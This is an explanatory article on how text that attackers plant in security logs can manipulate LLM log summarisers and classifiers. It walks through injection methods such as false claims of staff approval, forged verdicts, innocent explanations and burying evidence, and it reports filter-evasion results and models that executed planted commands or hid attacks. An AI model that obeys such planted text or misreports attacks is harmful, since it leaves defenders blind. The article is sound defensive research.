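# Semantic blindness: how LLM log summaries can be manipulated into hiding attacks

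## How attacker-written text gets into a security summary

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Its main evidence is logs, which record what web servers, login services, firewalls and cloud platforms did and for whom. A large organisation's systems produce far more logs than people can read, and after software sorts them, a SOC still gets thousands of alerts a day, many of them false alarms.

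Security companies now sell large language models to help read security logs. A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that takes in a passage and generates a continuation piece by piece. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. In a SOC, the model may work as a summariser, which describes a batch of log entries in prose, or as a classifier, which labels an entry or alert as, for example, benign or malicious. Both kinds of output are used in triage, which is deciding which alerts to close and which to pass to an analyst. According to Help Net Security's *A hollowed out data layer is making CISOs fly blind* (2026), every major security vendor had such a product on its roadmap or with early customers by August 2026.

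LLM log summaries are vulnerable because outsiders write part of what logs contain. Anyone who sends a request to a public web server chooses some of the text that the server stores. If a model later summarizes the log, that text can change the summary. The log may then record an attack correctly while the summary the analyst sees describes routine traffic.

### A web request becomes a log entry

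Suppose an attacker sends a request to an online shop's search page. Where the page expects a product name, the attacker puts a fragment of SQL, the language programs use to query databases, hoping the site will pass it to its database and the database will run it. This is called SQL injection. The attacker also adds some text to the browser name, a field in which software normally identifies itself to the server.

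The server writes one line about the request. Red Hat's *LogFormat*, a page in an old server manual, explains the fields of the common "combined" format. With invented values, the line for this request would hold the following.

| Field | Content in this example | Who decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | 203.0.113.40 | The server, from the network connection |
| Time | 02:14:07 | The server |
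| Requested address | The search page, with SQL in the search term | The outsider |
| Status code | 200, meaning the request succeeded | The server |
| Response size | 48 kilobytes | The server |
| Referring page | Blank | The outsider |
| Browser name | An ordinary browser name, then extra text | The outsider |

The requested URL, referring page and browser name are attacker-written fields, the parts of a log entry whose content an outsider chooses. The division is less clear in practice than in the table. When a website sits behind a proxy, a machine that relays traffic to it, the server sees only the proxy's address, and Teradata's *Apache Log Configuration* repeats the usual advice to log an address from a request header instead. A client can forge that header unless the proxy overwrites it. An outsider can also influence the status code and response size, since both depend on the request,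 but cannot write text into them.

Apache, the project behind one of the most widely used web servers, has long warned in its manual that log files may contain text supplied by the client. The warning concerned control characters, which can corrupt a log or the screen that displays it. Software can strip or encode these characters, but an English sentence contains none, so it passes through that kind of cleaning unchanged.

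Other logs have similar fields. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the body of a web request, the names that a machine looks up in the internet's directory (DNS) and the user names that somebody tries at a login prompt. A failed login still records the user name, so the attacker doesn't need an account. In tests for LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, the consultant Tom Neaves found that Windows recorded attempted user names several times longer than the 20 characters that the documentation allowed.

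In cloud logs, the names of stored files and the parameters of requests can also carry attacker-written text. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, divide a cloud log into fields the provider derives and fields the client supplies. They note that a provider should record what the client sent word for word, because an investigator needs the exact string. Their own system increases the exposure because it monitors a decoy storage area meant to attract intruders, and an intruder who can write to the decoy can choose file names for the defender to read.

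This differs from the older practice of breaking into a machine and deleting or editing its logs. Pandey and Bhujang assume an attacker who has no credentials, cannot access the internal network and cannot change a log once the defender has it. Every field in the shop's entry accurately records what arrived, so a check for tampering would find nothing wrong.

### From the SIEM to the model's prompt

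The server passes its line to the SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects log entries from many machines and raises alerts. The SIEM splits the line into named fields and compares them with signatures, the fixed patterns used in its rules. SQL in a search term is a familiar pattern, so the shop's SIEM probably raises an alert. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language models in network and IT operations, notes that such pipelines usually parse the entries, group them by machine or request, and score them for anything unusual before passing them to a model. Nothing in these steps requires discarding the browser name, which analysts like to have because attack tools sometimes identify themselves there.

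A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which engineers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) estimated one test dataset of logs at 32.76 million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4o has a window of 128,000. Some models now accept a million tokens or more, but that dataset would still be many times too large for them, so something must choose what the model sees. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, describes a typical summariser that first organises the entries by time, component or severity, then picks out the important ones, and then writes its summary.

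Many products make the choice with retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software searches the stored logs for the excerpts most relevant to the analyst's question and gives them to the model. An attacker's entry has no effect unless the search selects it, which does not always happen. In one setting of a test described in Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, the search never picked up the planted entry, so the entry could not have influenced the model. But the selection step looks for signs of attack, and an entry that records an attack has them. The shop's entry has already set off an alert, so a triage model may well receive it on its own.

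The chosen entries then go into a prompt, the complete text that the model receives, along with the analyst's question and a system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which might tell the model to act as a security analyst and answer in a given format. In the simplest design that Pandey and Bhujang tested, a program wrote out each entry as field names and values and put it in the message to the model, beneath a system prompt that did little more than assign a role. The test summariser in *The blind sentinel* put the role, log excerpts, output format and question in a single block. In that block, the shop's browser-name field, including the extra text, would be a line or two from the developer's instructions.

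Attacker-written text can also reach the model indirectly, when an analyst copies it into a trusted document that the model then summarises. Google's incident responders keep a ticket for each investigation, in which analysts note what they find. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, summarise the contents of 50 such tickets. The paper includes a paraphrased ticket in which an analyst's comment quotes the code behind a malicious scheduled job, although nobody was attacking the summariser in that study.

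The model outputs a label, a summary or a recommendation, such as blocking an address or taking no action. An analyst may read this output alongside the original log entries or instead of them. Some set-ups also send it automatically to a dashboard or ticketing system.

### Indirect prompt injection

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. The term refers to what can go wrong when a developer combines instructions and untrusted content in one prompt and relies on the model to keep them apart. The name comes from SQL injection, and in both cases a system treats somebody's data as a command. But the post argues that the comparison is misleading, because a database lets programmers send the command and the data separately, which protects a site from the classic attack. Current language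 models enforce no such boundary. Developers can mark log entries as data, and training can make a model more likely to respect the marking, but the model still receives instructions and entries as one sequence of tokens.

Anyone can attempt prompt injection directly, by typing at a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues (2023) gave the name *indirect prompt injection* to the case where the attacker never talks to the model and instead places text in data that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The definition fits logs without any stretching. Pandey and Bhujang nevertheless argue for treating logs as a distinct case, on the ground that delivery costs the attacker nothing. Someone who plants text on a web page has to hope that a user's assistant will fetch the page, whereas a defender records hostile traffic as a matter of course, and the request that carries the attack can carry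 the injected text too. ("Injected text" here means the words that an attacker puts into a log field to influence the model.)

The phenomenon has no settled name. Pandey and Bhujang call it "log-substrate prompt injection". Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, prefer "passive prompt injection", because the text sits in storage and takes effect only when an analyst queries the model. "Semantic blindness" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes ordinary speakers who are unaware of how their own words work according to some theory of meaning. It is not a standard term in security. Applied to log summaries, it is a loose label for a model that has the record of an attack in its context window but leaves the attack out of its summary. The similar phrase "selective blindness" has a technical sense in *What the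 Model Cannot See* (2026), where the attacker has tampered with the model so that it skips marked passages. In the shop's case, both the logs and the model are intact.

### A true summary and a false one

A good summariser, given the shop's entry, would write something like this:

> At 02:14 a client at 203.0.113.40 sent the search page a request containing SQL. The server accepted the request and returned 48 kilobytes, so the query may have run. An analyst should check what the database released.

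Now suppose that the extra text in the browser-name field poses as a note from the shop's own security staff, to the effect that the request was an approved test and needs no report. A model that accepts the note might write:

> Web traffic in this period was routine. A client at 203.0.113.40 used the search page and received a normal response. No action is needed.

Most of the details in the false summary are correct, including the address, the request to the search page, and the server's normal response. The summary misleads through its omissions and its closing verdict, and an analyst would have to open the original entry to notice.

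Pandey and Bhujang report a real output very similar to this one. They put their injected text in the requested address, rather than the browser name, of a log entry that contained an obvious SQL injection. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini described "routine application traffic" and added that the entry had already been classified as benign. Nobody had classified it, and the claim came from the injected text.

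### Concealment, alteration and misdirected action

The false summary is a case of *concealment*, which means output that omits an attack present in the input, plays it down or calls it harmless. Recommending no action on a real attack also counts, because the attack then goes uninvestigated.

The same field could have carried a request to report the SQL injection but give another machine's address as its source. A summary that did this would be an *alteration*, an output that reports the event with false details. The analyst would know about the attack but might block or investigate the wrong computer. LevelBlue's post, first published in September 2025, demonstrates alteration on a web server log, a remote-login log and a Windows event. All three summaries swapped the source address, and the Windows one also swapped the workstation's name. Neaves also writes that attackers can hide events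 altogether. He may be right, but none of his three outputs does so.

In a *misdirected action*, the model takes or recommends a step that helps the attacker. One model in *The blind sentinel* correctly reported a critical anomaly, then told the reader to send the details to the simulated attacker's email address. Models that can run commands can fail in more ways. In *LogJack* (2026), which tested debugging assistants on cloud logs, six of eight models could be led to execute code planted in the logs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which crafted requests led operations software to compromise the systems it managed.

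All of these are indirect prompt injection through logs, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. A model can swap an address and leave the rest of its report intact, whereas to hide the shop attack it must give an account that conflicts with the SQL a few words away. A model might often do the first and rarely the second. The remedies also differ. A simple program can compare the address in a summary with the address in the log, but it has nothing to compare when the summary leaves out an attack.

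Published success rates often obscure these differences. Karanjai and colleagues tested four attacker aims: concealing activity, generating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output. Their headline success rate of up to 88.2% covers all four. Only the first aim is concealment, and a false alarm does not distort a real event, so a SOC cannot use the figure alone to judge how often an attack would be left out of its summaries.

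Concealment is also hard to identify because models leave things out even when no attacker is involved. The Google analysts who compared Gemini's summaries with human ones found important details missing in 35% of cases. The model dates from 2024 and newer ones probably do better, and a missing detail is less serious than a missed attack, but an omission alone doesn't prove manipulation. A test of concealment has to start from the *baseline miss rate*, the share of attacks that the model misses when nobody is trying to mislead it, and measure how far the injected text raises it. For a classifier, researchers can easily count the *suppression rate*, the share of malicious entries that the model labels benign. A summariser gives no labels, so researchers usually report an *injection success rate*, the share of malicious entries for which the output meets the study's own criterion for serving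 the attacker. That criterion might not require the attack to go unreported.

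## How log content changes what the model reports

The shop's attacker could get the false summary by ordering the model to report nothing, posing as the shop's own staff, imitating the end of the log or an earlier verdict, offering an innocent explanation for the request, or burying the evidence so that the model overlooks it or never receives it. Only some of these methods require the model to follow an instruction in the log, which matters because much of the training against prompt injection teaches models which instructions to follow.

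### A plain order

The simplest injected text is a command to ignore earlier instructions and call the log entry benign. It works only if the model follows the command, in which case the model would label the entry benign without explanation or leave it out of the summary.

Models now often ignore such commands. Developers train them to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the developer's system prompt outranks the user's requests. Both outrank tool output, which is the text returned by a program the model calls, such as a log search. Plain commands never produced a benign label in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

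A direct instruction planted in a log can also expose the attack. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tried ten stock prompt injections on a GPT-4o agent that managed a simulated social network. An agent is a model that can run searches and commands in several steps. Every attempt failed, and in 53.6% of the runs the agent identified the planted log text as malicious.

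### Claimed authority

The extra text in the shop's browser-name field was written to look like a note from the security staff. An attacker can add an order to such a false claim, but the order works only if the model obeys it. The claim can also work without an order, because a model that believes somebody approved the test can conclude by ordinary reasoning that no action is needed.

Pandey and Bhujang think the model detects the attack but gives it less weight after processing the false claim. They inferred this from the model's outputs, without examining its internals. If they are right, a false summary could mention the SQL but describe it as authorised.

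*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) cites two studies outside security that found similar deference. Geng and colleagues found that phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user's message influenced models more than the system role did. Kumar and Chopra gave models trivia questions with a note, supposedly from a verified source, that supported a wrong answer. The note flipped 45–88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models. Those models had only their own knowledge to check the note against, whereas the shop's summariser can also see the SQL, so the rates may not carry over to logs.

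### A forged ending or verdict

Developers often put markers around log excerpts in a prompt. An attacker can write text that looks like the closing marker, so that whatever follows appears to come from outside the log. An attacker can also write text that looks like a finished classification. To be misled, the model only has to continue as though the analysis were already complete, as gpt-4o-mini did when it described an SQL injection as already classified.

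Pandey and Bhujang report that forged structure rarely produced an explicit benign label in summaries, although the one example they print contains such a label. Usually the summary omitted the attack, understated its seriousness or stated that no action was needed. A program that checked summaries only for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of these cases.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested a more extreme version of the same idea. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers added imitations of that reasoning to harmful requests. Forgeries with absurd justifications worked about as often as those with plausible ones (60% against 63%). When another model rewrote the forgeries in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Apparently the models did not weigh the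 argument at all, but continued as if they had already reached its conclusion themselves. A forged verdict in a log might work in the same way, though the study did not include one.

### An innocent explanation

An attacker can also supply a harmless reason for the suspicious event, such as a faulty component or a scheduled test. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injections, has categories for instructions that aren't phrased as commands and for instructions that address a human reader and don't mention AI. A pure explanation goes further because it contains no instruction, only an answer to the question the model has to resolve about what happened.

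Pasquini and colleagues tested something close to this on agents that diagnose and repair software faults. They planted text that gave a false cause for a burst of errors and recommended a fix that would weaken the system. They had triggered the errors themselves, so the false cause was consistent with the other evidence. Over 180 runs, the agents proposed the attacker's fix 90% of the time.

The resulting reports were more convincing than the planted text. In one, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software, which the attacker had not supplied, and included it in the false diagnosis. Manivannan and Alharthi similarly worry that false details from their own system would seem credible to the analyst because its other output had been accurate.

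The experiment is only partial evidence about concealment because the agents were misled into taking or recommending a harmful step, rather than into missing an attack. The planted text included a recommendation as well as an explanation, and the agents were looking for faults, not intruders. To hide the shop attack, an explanation would have to account for the SQL beside it. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attack failed somewhat more often against the newer GPT-4.1, sometimes because the model detected that the planted entries did not fit their context.

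### Burying the evidence

Some attackers may not need to inject text, because they can surround the evidence with ordinary-looking activity so that the model may miss it. According to *From Alerts to Intelligence*, large numbers of benign events in the context window distract a model from the attack events. The paper's system therefore first asks the model to pick out the most suspicious items, then adds related events.

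Some detectors average over the entries in a log, so adding ordinary entries dilutes the evidence of an attack. *NLLog* (2026) describes one that rewrites log entries as English and represents each session, a group of related entries, by a weighted average of their words. If all entries counted equally, one attack entry would make up a tenth of a ten-entry session but only a thousandth of a 1,000-entry session. The detector gives more weight to rare words, which should slow the dilution, but the paper still calls the architecture inherently vulnerable to flooding. Language models do not compute an average like this, so the figures do not apply directly to summarisers.

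The summary that results from burying may contain no false sentence. It describes the ordinary traffic correctly and leaves out the rest.

A model can also miss evidence because its search does not find it. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026), agents triaged alerts by searching a SIEM, and they were much more likely to dismiss real attacks when their searches returned no records. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, but the agents often treated it as a reason to close the alert. Nobody manipulated the logs in this study. An attacker might cause such empty searches deliberately by spreading an intrusion over several addresses, but the study did not test this.

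An attacker who buries evidence under a flood of log records can also hide their own injected text from the model. In experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, attacks succeeded less often on an online shop than on a social network, mainly because the shop produced more records that the attacker could not influence, which made the agent less likely to come across a planted entry.

### Why a summary is more exposed than a label

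Pandey and Bhujang found summaries easier to manipulate than labels in their tests, and they attribute this to the number of choices the model makes. A classifier picks one label from a short list, so the injected text can hide the shop attack only by moving the whole entry from "malicious" to "benign". When writing a summary, the model makes many smaller choices, including whether to mention the SQL, where to put it, how strongly to word it and what to recommend.

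An attacker can benefit from any of those choices. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who wants a SOC assistant to label an incident benign, omit signs of compromise, recommend closing the case or delay its escalation to an analyst. A summary can't apply a label, but it can do the other three, sometimes without a factual error. For example, "The search page received an unusual request" accurately describes the shop attack, but few analysts would investigate it urgently.

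Summaries shift emphasis even when nobody tampers with the source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared news interviews and product reviews with model-written summaries of them. Most models changed the framing, for example from negative to neutral, in about 15% of cases, and one small model did so in 34.5%. A passage's position in the source also affected whether the summary included it. These were older models, including GPT-3.5, and newer ones may do better. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), on financial analysis, cites research that found summaries of scientific studies often left out details about the limits of the findings. A summariser has to leave out most of its input, so an attacker only needs to influence what it omits to hide an attack.

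Experiments on other tasks suggest that small changes of this kind are also easier to induce than obvious ones. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of injected instruction. Some told the model to do something unrelated, such as advertise a product. Others asked for a normal-looking answer with an error in it, such as an announcement with the wrong starting time. The study tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and gave each kind of instruction three attempts on every task. In language tasks, the instructions to give a plausible but wrong answer succeeded on a larger share of tasks with every model, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. Even with Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection, they succeeded on 36.7% of tasks, compared with 3.2% for the unrelated instructions.

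One of the study's summarisation examples asks for only the most severe symptom of an illness and leaves out the common ones. A summary of the shop's traffic that leaves out the SQL omits information in the same way. The study didn't use security logs, and a model might be more suspicious of an instruction to leave out an attack than of one to leave out a common symptom. Still, a model's refusal to advertise a product is poor evidence that it would refuse to shorten an incident report.

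Omissions are also hard to catch afterwards, since a summary can be fully supported by its source and still leave out what mattered. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose a method that changes one chosen fact in the source, keeps the summary fixed and measures how much the summary's probability under a model changes. If the summary covers the fact, the probability should change noticeably. But someone has to choose the fact first, so in a SOC they would already need a reason to care about that entry.

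### The single-stream argument

David C gives the usual explanation for prompt injection, that instructions and data reach the model as one stream of tokens with no boundary between them. Because the model only ever predicts the next token in that stream, he doubts that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into acting on their behalf, and a log summariser's privilege is the analyst's trust.

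The argument is too strong if it means that models cannot tell who wrote what. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that chat software separates messages with special tokens that only the software can insert. If an outsider types the same characters, the software converts them into ordinary text tokens. The token after a real boundary names the role of the message, such as user or tool. To identify a passage's source, a model only has to look back to the last special token and read the role beside it. The paper notes that a two-layer network could do this.

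Current models don't reliably tell planted text from a user's request. Edelman and colleagues planted text in tool outputs that imitated both the boundary of a message and the wording of a user's request. In their own tests, on tasks such as managing email and calendars, the models carried out the planted request more than 95% of the time, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time. The attacker in these tests could insert any characters, which is not always possible in logs. One application that Pasquini and colleagues attacked logged web addresses in an encoded form, which garbled the planted text.

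To find out what models use instead, Edelman and colleagues showed them conversations with misleading cues and asked where a passage had come from. Fake boundaries fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading wording rarely did. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite tendency. The researchers trace this to training data in which the cues almost always agree. A message from a user, for example, sounds like one and carries the user's marker. A model can therefore learn an unreliable method and still identify sources almost perfectly until an attacker makes the cues disagree.

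After the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading wording, fake boundaries in the model's own format still fooled it. Training on fake boundaries gave no protection against misleading wording.

Ye and colleagues found a similar confusion inside four open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect which role's markers surrounded a passage. The training passages were identical across roles, so the probe could not learn to use style. Yet when the researchers placed user-style text in a tool message, the probe gave it a 76–88% probability of being the user's. Stating that the text came from the user could also raise this probability. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% for the commands that the probe rated least like user text to 70% for those it rated most like it. Ye and colleagues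 conclude that style overrides the markers. The results from Edelman and colleagues suggest a mixture of the two that varies between models.

An instruction's position also affects whether a model follows it. Laddha and colleagues gave 14 open-weight models pairs of conflicting instructions and varied only how the instructions were delivered. When both were in the same message, the models followed the first one in 72–95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, that advantage shrank and often reversed. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. If summarisers behave similarly, an analyst will rarely learn from the summary that the log contained a competing instruction.

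Some log tools do not use message roles to separate log entries from the user's instructions. In Pandey and Bhujang's simplest design, the log entries were in the user's message, so even a model that tracked roles perfectly would attribute the attacker's words to the user.

### What better separation would not fix

A model can obey an order planted in a log because it reads the order in the same stream as everything else, but models often ignore plain orders. Ye and colleagues suspect that models recognise familiar attacks rather than identify the source of the text. That would explain why old injections fail while new ones succeed, and it is consistent with the high success rates that Gong and colleagues got from less familiar requests.

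The innocent explanation is a more serious problem for the single-stream argument, because it can work without any confusion between data and instructions. A model is supposed to use log entries as information, and even if it attributed every word to the right source, it would still have to judge whether the explanation was true. A human analyst reading the original entry has the same problem, and a database fully protected against SQL injection can still store false information. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt-based attacks broadly enough to cover this. Under its definition, an attacker changes the data that reaches a model and so causes outputs based on untrusted data, whether or not that data contains a command.

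The table considers a hypothetical model that never mistakes log text for an instruction.

| Route | Would the route still work on that model? |
|---|---|
| Plain order | No |
| Claimed authority | Not when the claim only supports an order, but a false statement that staff approved the request could still mislead |
| Forged ending | No, because the text after it would still count as part of the log |
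| Forged verdict | Possibly, if the model took it for a genuine earlier finding |
| Innocent explanation | Yes |
| Burying the evidence | Yes |

Even perfect role tracking would not identify which parts of a log entry an attacker wrote. It would mark the shop's whole entry as tool output, although the server wrote the status code and the attacker wrote the browser name. To discount a false explanation, a model also has to know which fields outsiders can write, and the markers between messages do not include that information.

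## Why signatures and injection filters miss it

For the shop's request, a defender can check the SQL in the search term, the extra text in the browser name, and the summary the model writes. Signature rules are good at recognising the SQL. Injection filters, which scan text for prompt injection before a model reads it, are unreliable on the extra text. The false summary is ordinary English, so it contains little that either kind of tool can detect.

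### The SQL usually still raises an alert

Elastic, which makes a widely used SIEM, has a signature rule called *Web Server Potential SQL Injection Request*. The rule runs every five minutes, looks for several dozen fragments of SQL in requested web addresses, and rates a match as high severity. *SQL Injection Strings In URI* (Naung, Bencherchali and Oo, 2020) is a similar rule in Sigma, an open format that many SIEMs can use. It lists 30 strings and ignores requests that the server answered with "page not found".

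Text in the browser name doesn't change the SQL in the address, so either rule can still match the shop's entry. If one does, the attack is hidden only from someone who relies on the summary.

Elastic's rule skips any request whose browser name contains the name of one of 14 security scanners, because companies use these products to probe their own sites. But the sender writes the browser name, so an attacker can evade the rule by posing as a scanner, a false claim of authority that works without a language model.

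An alert doesn't guarantee that anyone looks at it, either. Elastic labels the rule as noisy. An earlier version was a low-severity "building block" rule, whose alerts stay off the analysts' main list by default and serve as input to other rules. That version also had looser patterns. One matched any address in which "if" came somewhere before "sleep", so a search for "gift sleepwear" would have triggered it.

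A SOC has the most reason to use a triage model for noisy alerts. According to Elastic, this rule's false alarms come mostly from authorised scanning, so injected text that describes the request as an approved test gives the explanation an analyst would already consider likely. Elastic advises analysts to compare the source address with the organisation's known scanning machines, which would expose the lie, but a model can do this only if it has a list of those machines.

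Signatures can also miss the SQL. Wagner and Soto (2002) considered it so easy to evade a signature by varying an attack that they left this kind of evasion out of their study, *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. The Sigma rule lists several fragments twice, once with ordinary spaces and once with the code that replaces a space in a web address, because each variation needs its own pattern. If an attacker finds a variation that the rule lacks, there may be no alert, and the summary may leave out the attack.

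### Injected text has no fixed form

An attacker who varies SQL can only write what the database will run. Text injected to mislead a model has no such limit, so an attacker can claim that a request was an approved test in countless ways and in many languages.

Pandey and Bhujang tested a program, similar to a signature for injected text, that replaced suspicious wording in log entries with a placeholder before the model saw them. They added it to a prompt that already marked log fields as untrusted. In summaries, the success rate of forged endings and verdicts fell from 75% to 27%. The rate for false claims of authority fell only from 44% to 35%, a difference close to the study's margin of error. A keyword list can match forged endings because they have to resemble the end of a log, but a claim of authority can use any job title or phrasing.

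An injection filter replaces the keyword list with a classifier, usually a small language model trained on examples of injections and harmless text. It scores each passage, and the operator sets the score above which a passage counts as an attack. Microsoft (2025) describes its Prompt Shields as a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. Google's equivalent, Model Armor, has three sensitivity levels for prompt injection. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* advises customers to start with one of the two less sensitive levels because the most sensitive raises many false alarms.

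Microsoft and Google Cloud describe injections mainly as commands. Microsoft defines a document attack as third-party content that is meant to gain unauthorised access or control and leads to "unintended commands or actions". Google Cloud's example is a plain order to ignore earlier instructions. The note in the shop's log contains no order or request for access.

A filter that checks only the text cannot determine whether such a note is true. Real scanners identify themselves in the browser name, and a real security team might label its test traffic with the same words an attacker would use. To tell them apart, the filter would need a record of which tests the shop had approved.

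### LogJack's test of filters

In *LogJack*, Harsh Shah tested filters on cloud logs. Shah injected 32 texts into realistic log entries, error reports and build records, and added ten harmless items for comparison. Each injected text contained a command that the attacker wanted an agent to run, such as one to grant extra permissions or send data out. Some texts were openly worded as overrides. In others, the command was disguised as a repair step from the company's own procedures or split across several lines. As the agents read the logs, the test software passed the same material to the filters, which recorded a verdict but blocked nothing.

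Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32, a text explicitly labeled as an override. Model Armor flagged none. Protect AI's open-source classifier flagged one and also flagged a harmless item. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect text that an agent's tools return, so Shah could not score it.

When Shah gave the filters the same injected texts without the log formatting, the filters detected all of them. Timestamps, service names and error messages had made the texts look like normal operations, an effect Shah calls "contextual camouflage".

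That explanation is plausible, but removing the log formatting also shortens the passage, so a filter might have missed the injection because it was a small part of a long text. Shah gives no breakdown for the bare texts. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports a similar but less consistent pattern on other material. Protect AI's classifier flagged three of five injected texts on their own and none of 19 complete test inputs. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of either, although it caught all three blunt control phrases. Surrounding material cannot explain Prompt Guard 2's failures there, because the classifier also missed the injected texts on their own.

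### Filters work on text that resembles their training data

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 downloadable filters on the text that tools return to agents. Two of the three test sets, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agents in settings such as banking and customer service. The third, BIPIA, inserts attacks into emails, tables and programming answers. For the two agent sets, Liu first replayed the correct tool calls in a clean environment to collect outputs known to be harmless, then planted attacks and repeated the calls.

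The table shows five of the filters. Each filter's detection rate is at the threshold where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. The last column shows how many harmless outputs each filter flagged at its default setting.

| Filter | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
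| Protect AI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

A filter's rank on BIPIA did not predict its rank on AgentDojo, with a correlation of 0.01 between the two rankings. Filters also raised false alarms. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had changed.

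Liu traces these differences to training. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short, separate prompts. When the 62 instructions appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on the instructions didn't help PIGuard detect them in a new context, which fits Shah's finding about logs.

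Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks. Its developers had trained it on structured documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between the sources checked and the test attacks. This suggests that log formatting is a gap in the older filters' training that developers could narrow. Liu did not test the commercial services that failed in LogJack, and Shah did not test the newer downloadable filters.

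Removing the formatting seems to be a weak remedy. When Liu stripped the field names from AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false alarms at its default setting fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, but at the stricter threshold the detector still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

These results are less encouraging for log summaries than the best rows of the table suggest. All the AgentDojo attacks try to make an agent do something, such as send money. BIPIA includes attacks that change how a model answers the user's request, which is closer to hiding an attack in a log summary. The Sheltron filter caught 87% of those, while a general-purpose model acting as a judge caught 1%. Liu had asked the judge about unwanted actions, which may explain its low rate. Liu also used fixed attack templates and treats the detection rates as upper bounds, because an attacker who knew the filter would adapt.

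The volume of entries also makes false alarms a problem. If a SOC screened 5,000 entries a day at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would get about 50 false flags a day, and probably far fewer real injections.

An attacker can also split the injected text across several log entries so that no single entry looks suspicious to a filter that judges entries separately. Karanjai and colleagues designed an attack of this kind and report a 76.4% success rate. A filter that checks the whole batch at once would receive all the pieces. Google Cloud states that Model Armor inspects each prompt on its own, so whether it receives them together depends on how the developer divides the log into prompts. Model Armor also doesn't decode encoded text, including the percent codes in web addresses, and many logs store addresses in that form.

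### What the filter makers promise

The makers don't claim that their filters catch everything. Microsoft says it designs its products assuming that some injections will succeed. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem that you solve and move on from. When Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google's bug-bounty programme, Google replied that bypasses of its AI safety filters were out of scope, however serious or easy.

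Microsoft's other measures limit what a successful injection can do by restricting the data a model can read, blocking known ways of sending data out and asking the user to approve certain actions. They help against theft and misdirected action but do little against concealment. A false summary can hide an attack without leaking data or triggering an action, and an analyst asked to approve closing a case may rely on that summary.

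A filter can help the attacker even when it correctly flags an injection. Microsoft tells developers to block a flagged prompt or take some other defensive step, and many agent systems drop the flagged text. If the shop's system dropped the whole log entry, the model would receive neither the note nor the SQL, and its summary would omit the attack. A SOC would do better to send the flagged entry to a person, or to remove only the browser name and report the removal. A defended summariser usually has other layers besides filtering.

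### Models that notice the injection

A model may also recognise injected text without a filter. In *LogJack*, Shah gave eight models tools for reading logs and running commands, and asked them to investigate and fix problems. Shah tested each model five times on each of the 32 injected texts, for 160 runs per model. The test software intercepted every command, so nothing harmful ran.

Models issued the planted command word for word in anywhere from 0% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). Results also depended on how the injected text was presented. GPT-4o resisted text with an obvious override marker in all five runs but obeyed text that cited a company procedure in all five.

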